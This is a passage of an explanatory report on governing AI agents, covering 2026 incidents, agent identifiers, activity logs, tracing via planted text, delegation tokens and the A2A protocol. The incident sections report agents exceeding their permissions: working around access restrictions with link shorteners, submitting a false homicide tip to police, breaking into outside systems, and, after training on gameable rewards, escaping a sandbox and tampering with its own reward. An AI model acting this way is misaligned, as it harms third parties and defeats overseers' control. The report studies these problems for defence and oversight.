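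A follow-up study also raises doubts about legibility. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results with other companies' models. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning might accept the same invalid grounds. AISI (2026) therefore wants test environments to prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

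### A false tip to the police

The hacking tests used unusual conditions, and neither Anthropic nor AISI claims that they show how agents behave in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases that were less severe but closer to everyday work. Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal.

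In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a tip. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions barred logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions."

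The agent had constraints, but they did not cover forms. Google's fixed rules would have had the same gap unless someone had thought to include forms. A sensible default against making false statements to strangers should have covered this gap, but it didn't. Monitoring did not catch the tip in time either. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police website marked the tip as spam, and that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, more than eleven weeks later. With an identifier on the submission, the police might have known at once that software had written it.

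According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The company is also changing its training to discourage what it calls persistence, the tendency to work around a restriction instead of stopping.

### OpenAI's pause and its halt system

OpenAI applied interruptibility to its own research when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In response, the company now runs its frontier training without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment barriers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes these changes and a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

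This is much faster than the hour AISI needed, but the 35 seconds begin when someone gives the shutdown order. In AISI's case, agents had been acting without permission for up to three days before anyone noticed, so a faster shutdown would have made little difference. Outside reviewers have also found gaps in developers' monitoring of their own agents. For now, detection looks weaker than shutdown.

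### Training, the missing practice

All these measures deal with an agent already inclined to misbehave. The white paper left out training because its effects were too hard to predict, but Anthropic has since run an experiment that weakens this reason. It trained a model on 80 real training environments in which the model could earn rewards by cheating. In simulated tests, the model then broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. None of the ordinary Claude models tested in the cybersecurity simulations misbehaved to the same degree.

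Anthropic ran the experiment on its own models, and it does not think cheating in training explains everything that went wrong in the summer. But faults in training environments are common enough to matter. When Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month in April, it flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could game. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. A baseline for developers could now reasonably include checking training environments for these faults, which only the developer can do.

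## Making agents visible: identifiers, monitoring and activity logs

Developers can inspect their own training environments, but outsiders usually know very little about the agents they deal with. The Philadelphia police learned that the false tip they received came from an AI agent only when Anthropic told them. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues ask how outsiders could get this information. They define visibility as knowing who uses AI agents, and where, why and how.

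Tests of a model reveal little about the agents that people later build on it, so Chan and colleagues propose agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs for agents already in use. They compare these measures to the ways people already monitor those who act for them, such as employers' staff reviews, shareholders' audited accounts and citizens' freedom of information requests. The deployer is the obvious party to run the identifiers, monitoring and logs. Everything the agent reads and writes already passes through the deployer's systems, whereas a bank or a shop sees only the requests that the agent sends to it.

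### Identifiers and agent cards

An agent identifier marks an agent's output to show that an agent is involved, or which one. An image can carry a watermark, although a determined user may be able to remove it, and a request to a bank's API can carry an extra line of text. Designers have to decide which outputs will carry an identifier. Some actions matter more than others, so an agent might mark every purchase but mark its requests for computing power only above a certain amount.

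The designer also has to decide who can see the mark. In a payment, this could be the bank, the person receiving the money, or both. Other agents may also need to see it for anyone to notice problems between agents.

Finally, the mark can be more or less specific. A label saying "An AI agent sent this" is enough for someone who only wants to know whether they are talking to a person, but tracing a harm requires a unique identifier for one agent instance. Services already have user accounts and API keys, which are roughly passwords for software, but *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that these do not identify an agent across different services. A request might also include the name of a well-known AI system, but any attacker can include that name too.

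An identifier is more useful when it links to further information, which *Visibility into AI Agents* calls an agent card. The card can describe the underlying system, including its test results and past incidents. It can also describe the particular instance, including its goal, its tools and permissions, how long it should run and whether another agent started it. The card can also name the people and companies involved, such as the user, the developers and the compute provider.

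Chan and colleagues suggest that the card could record both the goal the user gave and the goal the agent appears to be pursuing. Recording the agent's apparent goal would be very valuable but very hard, because a deployer that could reliably tell what its agent was pursuing would already have solved much of the problem. They also think a card should hold more detail for riskier activities, since a fuller card takes more resources to produce and reveals more about the user.

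*IDs for AI Systems* develops this idea further and models its IDs on aircraft tail numbers, which can be used to look up the maintenance history of one plane as well as facts about every plane of its type. If one instance starts others, their IDs should link back to it, so that an investigator who finds one sub-agent can find the rest. Chan and colleagues admit that a user could break the link by manually copying the text of an old session into a new one.

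### Monitoring and logs as policy

The OpenAI white paper had already proposed automatic monitoring. Chan and colleagues add that this monitoring need not store any data. A messaging app can delete an abusive message as soon as it is sent without keeping a copy of anyone's chats, and a deployer can check an agent's actions in the same way. This matters to companies that don't want a supplier holding their trade secrets. Some cloud providers already offered such terms in 2024, although Google's "no-logging" option kept logs for 72 hours.

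This kind of monitoring suits clear rules, such as a spending cap or a ban on a certain tool. It can also catch some problems that don't show up in any single agent. If several shops' pricing agents raise their prices together, each increase may look normal while the pattern suggests collusion. A monitor could use identifiers to work out which agents had been in contact. Chan and colleagues would also flag an agent that is gaining unusual influence, for instance by starting many sub-agents. The deployer could pause it until the user confirms, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud.

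Because monitoring happens in real time, it misses harm that shows up only over many actions, such as a shopping agent's slight preference for its own developer's products. Detecting such a bias requires activity logs, which are stored records of what an agent received and did.

A log can be a brief summary, a sample of the agent's actions or a full record that includes its reasoning, its tool use and every change to its memory. Deployers and service providers can both keep logs. A deployer's logs are better for working out why an agent did something, and a service provider's logs are better for seeing how the agent affected that service. Some logs may need to be kept for years after the agent stops running. Investigators may also have to combine several logs, because a user can shut down one agent and give its memory to a new one.

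Detailed logs cost more to store and take more expertise to read, and people can still miss the relevant entry. Anthropic missed one of the four break-ins described earlier when it first searched its own records.

### Following a scam payment

Suppose an agent poses as a landlord and persuades a woman looking for a flat to pay a £1,500 deposit. It then moves the money abroad through a bank's API, and its request carries an identifier. When she reports the scam, the bank finds the identifier on the transfer and looks up the agent card, which names the deployer. The bank passes this to a regulator, who asks the deployer to investigate. The deployer's log shows that the user told the agent to run the scam, so the deployer stops the agent and any sub-agents linked to its identifier. The police then get a warrant for the user's name.

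*IDs for AI Systems* describes a similar case with scam phone calls, in which one agent starts sub-agents at several deployers. The phone company records each sub-agent's ID, and the police can follow the links between IDs back to the original user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the police might also find the user by asking internet providers to trace the addresses the calls came from, so IDs may only save time.

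The investigation fails if the transfer carries no identifier. The scammer could choose a deployer that doesn't attach one, run a model on their own hardware, or have the agent click through the bank's website as a person would. The bank could refuse requests without an agent ID, but that would also block people and ordinary software, which don't have one. Chan and colleagues noted in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that services with this mix of users may struggle to require IDs. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests limiting how many requests an unidentified agent can make instead of refusing them all. That would hinder a spammer, but it wouldn't stop a scammer who has already found a victim and needs only one transfer.

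A forged identifier is easier to deal with. If the scammer invents an ID and claims that a reputable deployer issued it, the bank can check for the deployer's digital signature, which the scammer can't produce. Ordinary encryption stops anyone from altering a genuine ID on its way to the bank.

Stolen identifiers are more dangerous. The scammer copies a genuine ID from someone else's agent and attaches it to the request to the bank. The signature is valid, so the police go to an innocent user's home. The technical defence is to tie the ID cryptographically to each output, so that a copied ID does not match a new request. Chan and colleagues still worry that people will trust the system too much, and that anyone it wrongly identifies may lack the money or expertise to show where it failed. They say investigators should probably never rely on an ID alone.

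Even a genuine ID on the right agent can mislead. If an attacker hijacked the agent through prompt injection, the ID points to a user who did nothing wrong, and only a log of what the agent read would reveal the attack. The card may also be out of date. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the system. The procedure also depends on the deployer responding to inquiries.

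### When a record of the agent is a record of its user

These measures reveal more about people as they become more effective. If an agent handles someone's shopping, messages and appointments, its log records much of that person's life. Chan and colleagues point out that agents may be easier to watch than people because so much of what agents do passes through one deployer. A government or deployer could exploit this to spy on people, which is the objection their paper treats most seriously.

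Identifiers can expose users to tracking even if nobody reads the logs. An ID can work like a tracking cookie in a web browser, since any two services that see the same ID can combine their records. Chan and colleagues expect that advertisers could single out a long-running agent and try to influence what it buys for its user, and that political campaigns could similarly try to influence votes. A deployer could reduce the tracking by giving its agent a different ID at each service and keeping a list that connects them, which would still let it match complaints about the agent from several places. The deployer could still follow the user across services, but it can do that already.

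*Visibility into AI Agents* offers several remedies, chiefly collecting information in proportion to risk, so that an agent trading shares would leave a fuller record than one planning a holiday. The US futures market regulator already does something similar by collecting identifying details on traders whose transactions exceed a threshold.

Chan and colleagues would also limit access to the data deployers collect, in both detail and quantity. A researcher might get only statistics, an auditor might get records without names, and an investigator might get a named user's records after showing a compelling need, perhaps to an independent adjudicator. The quantity could range from a single record to the whole archive. They also mention data trusts, in which users or their representatives decide who may use the data.

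Limits on access would probably work well against a curious official or a company that wants more data than it needs. They would protect less against the deployer, which would still hold the full log, or a hacker who gained access to it. A data trust could refuse a company's overly broad request, but it would have to obey a court order. It would also need representatives whom millions of users trust. Chan and colleagues discuss data trusts only briefly.

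Collecting less is the strongest protection, since nobody can steal or seize a record that doesn't exist. But it conflicts with the purpose of keeping logs. The biased shopping agent does nothing risky on any one day, so few of its records would be kept under a rule based on risk, and the bias might never be discovered. The limits on detail help here, because statistics on purchases could reveal the bias without naming anyone.

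None of these remedies restrains a government that ignores its own rules or decides for itself which activities count as risky. They look adequate for most commercial uses of agents in countries with independent courts. Elsewhere they depend on the goodwill of the people they are supposed to restrain, and users would be safer if deployers kept no logs.

Chan and colleagues called for more study of how the three measures would work and how to limit the damage, and suggested voluntary standards as a way to learn. They did not ask governments to impose the measures. The follow-up likewise recommends "limited experimentation", mainly where agents move large sums of money or contact people. A voluntary scheme would help deployers learn a good deal about the costs, but it would reveal little about scammers because, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, they would not join.

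### Copies, swarms and the problem of counting

A tail number can identify a plane because the plane remains a single object. Agents are harder to label, as Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) explain in *AI Identity*, because anyone with a model's trained parameters can run many copies at once, and an agent's instructions, tools and credentials can all change while its name stays the same. They distinguish four things that people call an agent's identity: the trained model, the agent configured from it, the particular process running on a machine, and the authority that a person has delegated to it. Identifying one of these reveals little about the others. For example, a certificate can prove that the right program is running without showing whether someone has hijacked it.

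Otsuka and colleagues found that no existing standard covers an agent's identity from setup to shutdown. Practice is further behind. They report that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities. Another 45.6% run agents on shared API keys, so their records may not show which agent did what.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses a story set in 2030 to show how hard it could become to identify the agents behind an action. A man lets his Claude assistant speed up his home internet. It starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of small, cheap agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later the FBI comes to his door because his network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The small agents no longer exist. A system that identified itself as a particular build of Claude approved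 one of the changes, and nobody admits to running it. Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors the story contains, and the answer could be one, eighteen or some other number.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law might need. Thin identity connects each action of an AI to a human who can answer for it. The bank in the scam case needed this, and they cite *IDs for AI Systems* as an approach that could provide it. Thick identity separates AI agents from one another as actors, each with stable goals of its own.

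Most writers on AI liability think thin identity is enough, because the law can pressure the humans and leave them to control the software. Arbel and colleagues reply that agents increasingly make decisions that no human reviews, in pursuit of goals that don't quite match those of their makers or users. If breaking a rule helps such an agent reach its goal, it will sometimes do so without telling anyone. A penalty that set back the agent's goal could deter it, but only if the penalty fell on that agent and not on another copy. The argument assumes that agents respond to incentives, not that they are conscious.

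Their solution is a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans own and AIs run. It can hold money and computing power, make contracts and face lawsuits, and each of its official acts must carry a digital certificate. The certificate provides thin identity because it leads to the owners. Thick identity is supposed to emerge over time. The AIs in charge would want to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, because any others might waste or steal the A-corp's resources. A-corps that shared control with the wrong AIs would run out of money, and the remaining ones would each behave like a single agent with consistent goals and a reason to avoid fines.

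The thin half of this proposal looks workable for contracts and payments, because they have legal effect only if the law recognises them. It is less clear how it would help in the router case, because an agent can join a neighbour's network without presenting a certificate, and an act without a certificate does not count as the A-corp's.

The argument for thick identity rests on a prediction about the long-run effects of competition. It also assumes that an A-corp has something to lose. A scammer could set one up, have its agents drain its assets and abandon it, as people already do with shell companies, although the police could start by investigating the registered owner. Thin identity would have been enough for the incidents known so far. In the one involving Claude and the Philadelphia police, for example, working out who was responsible did not require a theory of Claude's goals. The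 case for thick identity grows stronger if agents come to run for months with little supervision, which is the future *How to Count AIs* mostly addresses.

### Tracing an agent through planted text

An agent that carries no identifier may still leave a trace with the company that supplies its model. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face could see the attack but not who was behind it, while OpenAI separately noticed something odd in its own tests. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the source became clear only when the two investigations were connected, and proposes a way to connect the two sides deliberately.

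The method starts when a victim reports an agent to an authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. The authority plants a distinctive signal in something the agent will read, perhaps a reply to a scam message, and notes the time. It then asks model suppliers to search their logs from around that time. If the signal appears in text an agent sent to the model, the supplier can identify the account the agent was using. The agent doesn't have to cooperate, and ordinary users don't have to identify themselves in advance.

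The simplest signal is an unusual string of characters, such as a made-up reference code. In the tests, searches found every code the researchers put into a conversation. On web pages, the main difficulty was getting the code to the model, because some tools strip or summarise a page first. An operator who wants to hide can also defeat this method by having software reword everything before the model sees it.

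For such cases, Chocron and colleagues use features that survive rewording, such as the writer's tone or the way a page is organised. A single feature, such as an angry tone, is too common to identify anyone. The authority therefore picks several at random from a long list and keeps its choice secret, and the supplier looks for sessions that contain most of them. The table gives results with five planted features, where a match required three in conversations and four in the other settings.

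| Setting | Found, no evasion | Found, operator rewords everything | Found, operator targets the listed features | Unrelated sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Even a rate of 1.5% in the last column produces 150 false matches alongside the correct one if 10,000 unrelated conversations are under way during the search. Planting nine features and requiring six lowers the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 false matches, but the search then finds only 79% of the marked conversations. That is accurate enough to draw up a shortlist, but nowhere near enough to accuse anyone. Repeating the search with a new set of planted features should shrink the list, provided the same unrelated accounts don't match by chance again.

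An operator who knows the full list of features can try to evade detection by rewriting every message to remove them, and with five features in a conversation this usually works. With nine, the supplier still found 84.7% of the marked conversations, and the rewriting removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers from the messages. Losing that many of the numbers its victims send would make it hard for a scam agent to operate. The operator could instead discard every conversation that looks marked, but at the stricter setting this would also discard 84% of the unmarked ones.

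These are laboratory results. An AI model wrote the conversations, and the marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. The method also can't cover people who run a model on their own hardware.

Tracing depends on suppliers keeping searchable logs of what their customers' agents read, at least temporarily, and business customers pay some suppliers not to keep them. The same privacy terms that protect a law firm would also protect a scammer. Tracing could also become a surveillance tool if, for example, a government planted text to unmask the person behind a dissident's agent. Chocron and colleagues want suppliers to accept requests only from authorised parties, record each request and review every match before acting on it. They assume that the supplier is honest, and these safeguards depend on that.

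### The engineers' debate in late 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, took up some of these questions in 2026. In May, engineers including staff from Ericsson and Microsoft requested a session on common audit records for agents. Their request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), explains that existing logs and permission systems each capture part of what happens, but none lets an investigator trace an action across several organisations and find out who started it and under what authority. A draft design, the IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), aims to make it possible to reconstruct the full chain from the user's intent to the final action.

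Not everyone thought this needed a new group. In the IETF mailing-list exchange *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026), the engineer Thomas Fossati saw "quite a lot of overlap" with groups already working on software identity and delegated permissions. The IETF turned down Kühlewind's request in July, but engineers discussed the proposal at its San Francisco meeting in November.

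The digital identity consultant Heather Flanagan left that meeting asking why anyone wants to identify agents at all. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) gives several reasons. The most compelling is liability, for instance when an agent overspends on a trip. A website might also serve agents better if it could recognise them, and it needs to keep malicious ones out. Some businesses have a more self-interested reason, because an agent that compares prices and buys the cheapest ticket doesn't view advertisements.

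Each of these purposes needs different information, and some may not require identifying the agent. A service can check that an agent has permission to do something without learning who gave the permission. Knowing which software sent a request is almost no help in deciding whether to allow it. Flanagan thinks deciding when to use the new mechanisms, and what information to send through them, will be at least as hard as building them.

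Her main concern is the privacy of the person using the agent. Visiting several airline websites reveals an interest in flying, but telling an agent to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets the user to a job interview without their employer finding out reveals much more. No single company in the transaction needs all of that information, though an audit trail from the user's intent to the ticket would contain most of it. The engineers would have to decide who could combine it.

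## Agent infrastructure: shared systems outside the agent

Common audit records are one example of what Chan and colleagues call agent infrastructure, meaning technical systems and shared protocols outside agents that shape how agents interact with the world. They compare agents to drivers. Training a model to follow instructions is like giving driving lessons, while agent infrastructure is like traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras, which reduce accidents even when some drivers are bad.

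Agents would still need such systems even if they were better trained. Developers cannot yet make a model that reliably resists prompt injection, so a business that deals with agents may want more than the developer's word. The business will also meet agents from many developers, and one developer's training doesn't improve another's agents. Even a perfectly behaved agent can't prove to a stranger whom it is acting for unless both sides accept some method of proof.

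Infrastructure can also pressure developers to improve their agents. Web browsers warn users about sites that lack HTTPS encryption. Agents could similarly refuse to deal with other agents that lack certain safeguards, which would also limit the damage those agents could do.

Chan and colleagues sort agent infrastructure into three functions, and most of it extends something that already exists. Agent identifiers also count as attribution.

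| Function | Infrastructure | Familiar counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Identity binding | Number plates and vehicle registers |
| Attribution | Certification | Certificates that show who owns a website's domain |
| Interaction | Agent channels | Guest Wi-Fi networks |
| Interaction | Oversight layers | Banks' fraud alerts |
| Interaction | Communication protocols | The web's own protocols, such as HTTP |
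| Interaction | Commitment devices | Escrow payments |
| Response | Incident reporting | Confidential safety reports in aviation |
| Response | Rollbacks | Disputed credit card payments |

### Attribution

Identity binding links an agent, or particular actions it takes, to a legally recognised person or company whose identity has been verified. The identity need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only when necessary, much as internet providers share customers' details in criminal investigations.

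Banks already verify their customers, and many websites let people log in with an account they hold elsewhere. An agent that uses such an account can be traced to its owner, though often only to a pseudonym. When Chan and colleagues wrote, nothing comparable existed for two agents dealing directly with each other. Platforms have a reason to want binding, because without it one person can pose as thousands. Chan and colleagues cite someone who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it from fake accounts. Because the main drawback of binding is the loss of anonymity, which protects whistleblowers among others, Chan and colleagues would not require it for every use of agents.

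Certification lets a user, deployer or auditor make verifiable claims about an agent. A certificate might state which tools the agent can use, how much autonomy it has, or whether it deletes confidential information after a negotiation. The main limit is that nobody can yet guarantee how an agent will behave in general, so certifiers can honestly make only narrow claims.

The certifier may also be careless. TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, perhaps because a lax seal most helps companies that could not earn trust any other way. Chan and colleagues suggest oversight of certifiers and more transparency about how they work.

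### Interaction

An agent channel is an interface for agents, separate from the one people use. An online shop might allow more requests through its agent channel than through its ordinary website, to encourage agents to use it. In an emergency, the shop could close the channel until the danger passed while people kept shopping on the website. One such emergency is the spread of a "worm", a piece of text that hijacks an agent and makes it pass the text on. Researchers have shown that worms can spread from agent to agent.

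The channel does not address agents that keep using the human website. Chan and colleagues thought it might be urgent to encourage agent channels because agents were still bad at using websites designed for people. As agents get better at using these websites, they have less need for a separate channel.

An oversight layer monitors an agent to detect when someone should step in, and gives that person a way to do so. It resembles the monitoring and approvals in OpenAI's white paper, but Chan and colleagues also consider people other than the user. For instance, a manager could review what employees' agents do, and an insurer could set premiums using data on how often reviewers reject an agent's actions.

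Oversight layers make agents more useful, so companies have a reason to build them, but perhaps not the layers users would most want. Large social media companies have not let users reduce the sensationalist content they see, perhaps because it brings in advertising revenue. An AI company that profits when its agents buy things could be just as slow to offer strict limits on buying.

Communication protocols are rules for how agents find and message each other. Existing services often assume a human user, as when Gmail requires access to a phone number to open an account. A shared protocol would let agents collaborate on a project or warn each other about a security flaw, but it would also give spammers and worms a way to reach them. Whoever writes the protocol could design it for their own benefit. A company funded by advertising, for example, might prefer one that makes it hard for agents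 to block adverts.

Commitment devices help when two agents would both gain from a deal but neither can trust the other to keep it. In an escrow arrangement, the buyer's agent pays a third party, which passes the money on once the goods arrive. Agents can also use smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that pay automatically when a condition is met. These work well if the software can check the condition itself. For a condition it can't check, such as whether a roof has been repaired, someone reliable has to report the result.

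Chan and colleagues suggest that future agents running AI companies could promise not to build systems above a certain level of capability without adequate safeguards, as long as their competitors made the same promise. But a device that makes promises binding would be just as useful to agents cooperating at other people's expense, such as pricing agents forming a cartel.

### Response

A deployer can see what its agent sends but often can't see what happens next. If the agent passes malicious code to someone else's agent, only the recipient may notice the harm. Incident reporting would collect such observations from people and agents. It may be the only source of information about agents that people run on their own computers, because no deployer monitors them.

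Several organisations already collect reports of AI incidents, but when Chan and colleagues wrote, none of their schemes required a company or government to respond. Agents could also overwhelm a reporting system with convincing false reports. The main limit is that victims may have little to report or, like the Philadelphia police, may not know that an agent was involved.

Rollbacks undo what an agent has done. Banks already reverse fraudulent payments, and social media companies take down posts. Two users could agree that a trade between their agents is void if an independent monitor finds that one agent hijacked the other. In the cheesecake example, a rollback would mean cancelling the plane ticket.

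An airline might object to rolling back an agent's booking, since it has held a seat it could have sold to someone else. US law gives customers the right to dispute fraudulent credit card charges, and Chan and colleagues think governments might have to intervene for agents too. Easy rollbacks could also make developers and users careless, because someone else would bear the cost of their mistakes. Requiring users to pay a premium or the first part of each loss would reduce this problem. Rollbacks cannot help when an agent has leaked a secret or injured someone.

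### A payment with a spending cap

Suppose the user in the cheesecake example gives the agent a credit card number and tells it to spend at most £40 on ingredients. Only the model's reliability would then prevent the agent from buying a plane ticket, and the seller wouldn't know about the limit.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a safer method. It extends OAuth, the protocol that lets someone give a calendar app access to their airline bookings without handing over a password, and OpenID Connect, which adds a way to confirm who the user is. Applied to the ingredients, it would work like this:

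1. The user logs in to an identity provider, a service that websites trust to confirm who people are. The provider issues a signed digital record of the user's identity, called an ID token.
2. The user registers the agent with the provider, or the company supplying the agent does this in the background. A second token identifies the agent and can describe its limitations.
3. The user signs a delegation token that refers to the other two. It gives this agent permission to spend up to £40 at a particular grocery shop before midnight, and tells the shop where to check whether the user has withdrawn the permission.
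4. The agent chooses £31 worth of ingredients and presents the tokens to the shop.
5. The shop's software checks that the tokens are genuine, that the permission still stands and that the order is within the limit. It then charges the card the user has stored with the shop.

The agent never sees the card number, so it can't pay an airline. Planted text can't override the cap, as with the price limits in Google's security design, but here the shop's software enforces it. If the user withdraws the permission, the shop's next check fails, but orders the shop has already accepted still stand.

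Someone has to keep a running total of the agent's spending, or the agent could place several £31 orders that each pass the check. A single shop can do this easily, but if the user allows £40 across five shops, they need a shared record, perhaps kept by a payment company.

The cap also leaves the agent free to spend £40 on the wrong things. South and colleagues distinguish between limiting an agent's resources, such as the files it can open, and limiting its tasks. Software can reliably enforce limits on resources. A task such as "buy only what the recipe needs" is much harder to turn into fixed rules, and a model may misread an instruction in plain language or follow one planted by an attacker.

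South and colleagues suggest having a model translate the user's words into formal rules, which the user then reviews. For example, a user might ask an agent to work on one project but stay out of the financial folders. The model would list the folders the agent may open and those it may not. The review protects the user only if they notice any folder on the wrong list. South and colleagues leave testing the reliability of these translations to future work.

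### When agents pass permissions on

OAuth suits agents less well than this example suggests. Otsuka and colleagues explain that it assumes a person is present to consent and that one app then contacts one service. Agents often act long after the user has gone and contact several services in a single task. Deployers who use OAuth unchanged tend either to let the agent pose as the user or give it credentials with far too much access.

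Sub-agents add to the difficulty. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for a new identity protocol, points out that when an agent exchanges its OAuth token for a new one to pass on, the new token doesn't record the original chain of permission. The agent also can't narrow the permission on its own before passing it on. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension, would require services to check the whole chain and forbid agents from passing on more authority than they have.

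By late 2026 researchers had several ways to control the permissions that agents pass to sub-agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes cryptographic tokens that stop anyone from widening a permission as it passes down the chain, and intermediaries that hold passwords and keys so that the agent never has them. Another method lets a sub-agent that works for two users keep working when only one of them withdraws permission. None of these methods replaces a running total of what the agent and its sub-agents spend. Without one, an agent with £40 could start three sub-agents and give each a £40 limit, allowing them to spend £120 between them without anyone widening a permission.

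A valid token also doesn't settle who is legally responsible. In *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Blycha, Myint and colleagues call this the "legal attribution gap". A token can show that a purchasing agent had technical permission to use a company's account, but not whether the employee who granted it had the authority to do so. They propose a legal registry that ties each agent to one or more identified people or companies, with contracts in software that the system checks whenever the agent acts. They consider some infrastructure of this kind essential to any economy that includes autonomous machines, but they list empirical testing of their own design as an open question.

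### What one company can do alone

A company can put an oversight layer over its purchasing agents whatever its suppliers do, and it can restore its own database after an agent deletes something. But an agent identifier is useless unless others recognise it, and a communication protocol needs at least two parties. Chan and colleagues say that organisations with few resources might therefore start with the tools they can use on their own, but take no position on which infrastructure matters most.

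A company can roll back changes to its own records on its own, but it needs the seller's cooperation to roll back a purchase. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe the same problem more generally. They distinguish between systems in which one organisation governs every agent, shared environments with agreed rules, and the open internet, which has no central authority. In each successive setting, the deploying organisation can implement fewer of the necessary controls itself.

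Systems that need wide adoption are also hard to replace. Internet providers use the Border Gateway Protocol to tell each other where to send traffic, but the protocol cannot verify what they say. In 2008 a Pakistani provider trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally took the site down worldwide. There is a version that verifies the information, but providers have been slow to adopt it, partly because the benefits depend on many others switching too. Chan and colleagues worry that an insecure protocol for agents could become entrenched in the same way.

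### What companies had built by late 2026

Companies have made the most progress on communication. Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now oversees A2A, IBM merged its rival protocol into A2A in August 2025, and version 1.0, the first stable specification, followed in March 2026. An agent using A2A publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to contact it. Other agents read the card and send the first agent work. A companion standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), connects agents to tools and data.

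Version 1.0 added signed cards, which let an agent check cryptographically whose card it is reading. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) also describes a related Agent Payments Protocol with more than 60 supporters. The payments protocol can be used with another protocol to record cryptographic evidence that a user consented to a purchase, which is close to what South and colleagues proposed.

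The 150 organisations are supporters of A2A, and the figure comes from the protocol's own backers. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, reported in November that only 5 of 22 AI firms used it. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, a team at the data company Eon reports that the protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking a question, or enough information about sources for a second person to check the answer. The team would choose A2A again despite these gaps.

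Updating the protocol has already forced developers to revise programs that read the old message format. The Agentic AI Foundation's developer guide, *A2A v1.0*, explains that the new version changed how agents write their messages. Even the status "working" became "TASK_STATE_WORKING". Such changes will become more expensive as more companies depend on the protocol, which is a good reason to fix the gaps in identity soon.

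Tools for responding to harm are much less developed. Monitoring still takes place mostly inside individual companies' systems, and shared standards for recording what agents do are only starting to emerge. The most likely reason is that the benefits go to people other than the companies that would adopt these tools. A company gains customers and partners by adopting a communication protocol, but it risks its reputation by reporting its agent's mistakes, and a seller that agrees to reverse purchases takes on a cost.

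### When governments should step in

In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Alan Chan expects private companies to build most of the infrastructure agents need. Users prefer agents they can control, so developers have a reason to offer spending limits and undo functions. Agents are also more valuable when they can interact with websites and each other. But companies may set default spending limits too high or hide the undo button, in which case some regulation may be necessary.

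Chan thinks the incentives are weaker for risks that affect everyone, because few customers choose an agent for its effect on the wider economy. For example, one prompt injection on a supplier's website could hijack the stock-management agents of every business that uses the same product. To catch such attacks early, companies could pool anonymised data about their agents' behaviour. They could also agree on circuit breakers, rules for temporarily restricting agents in an emergency, like the trading halts on stock exchanges.

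In Chan's view, the only task that clearly requires a government is giving others a way to verify official IDs. If a business's agent shows a supplier an official ID, the supplier needs something like the government's public key to check it. For everything else, Chan would have governments first watch for problems, for instance by having consumer protection agencies test new agents. If companies fall short, governments could regulate them, bring them together to agree on standards, or set up institutions to provide what is missing. Chan also warns that governments may lack the skills to build such systems, and that people may avoid government-built ones for fear of surveillance.

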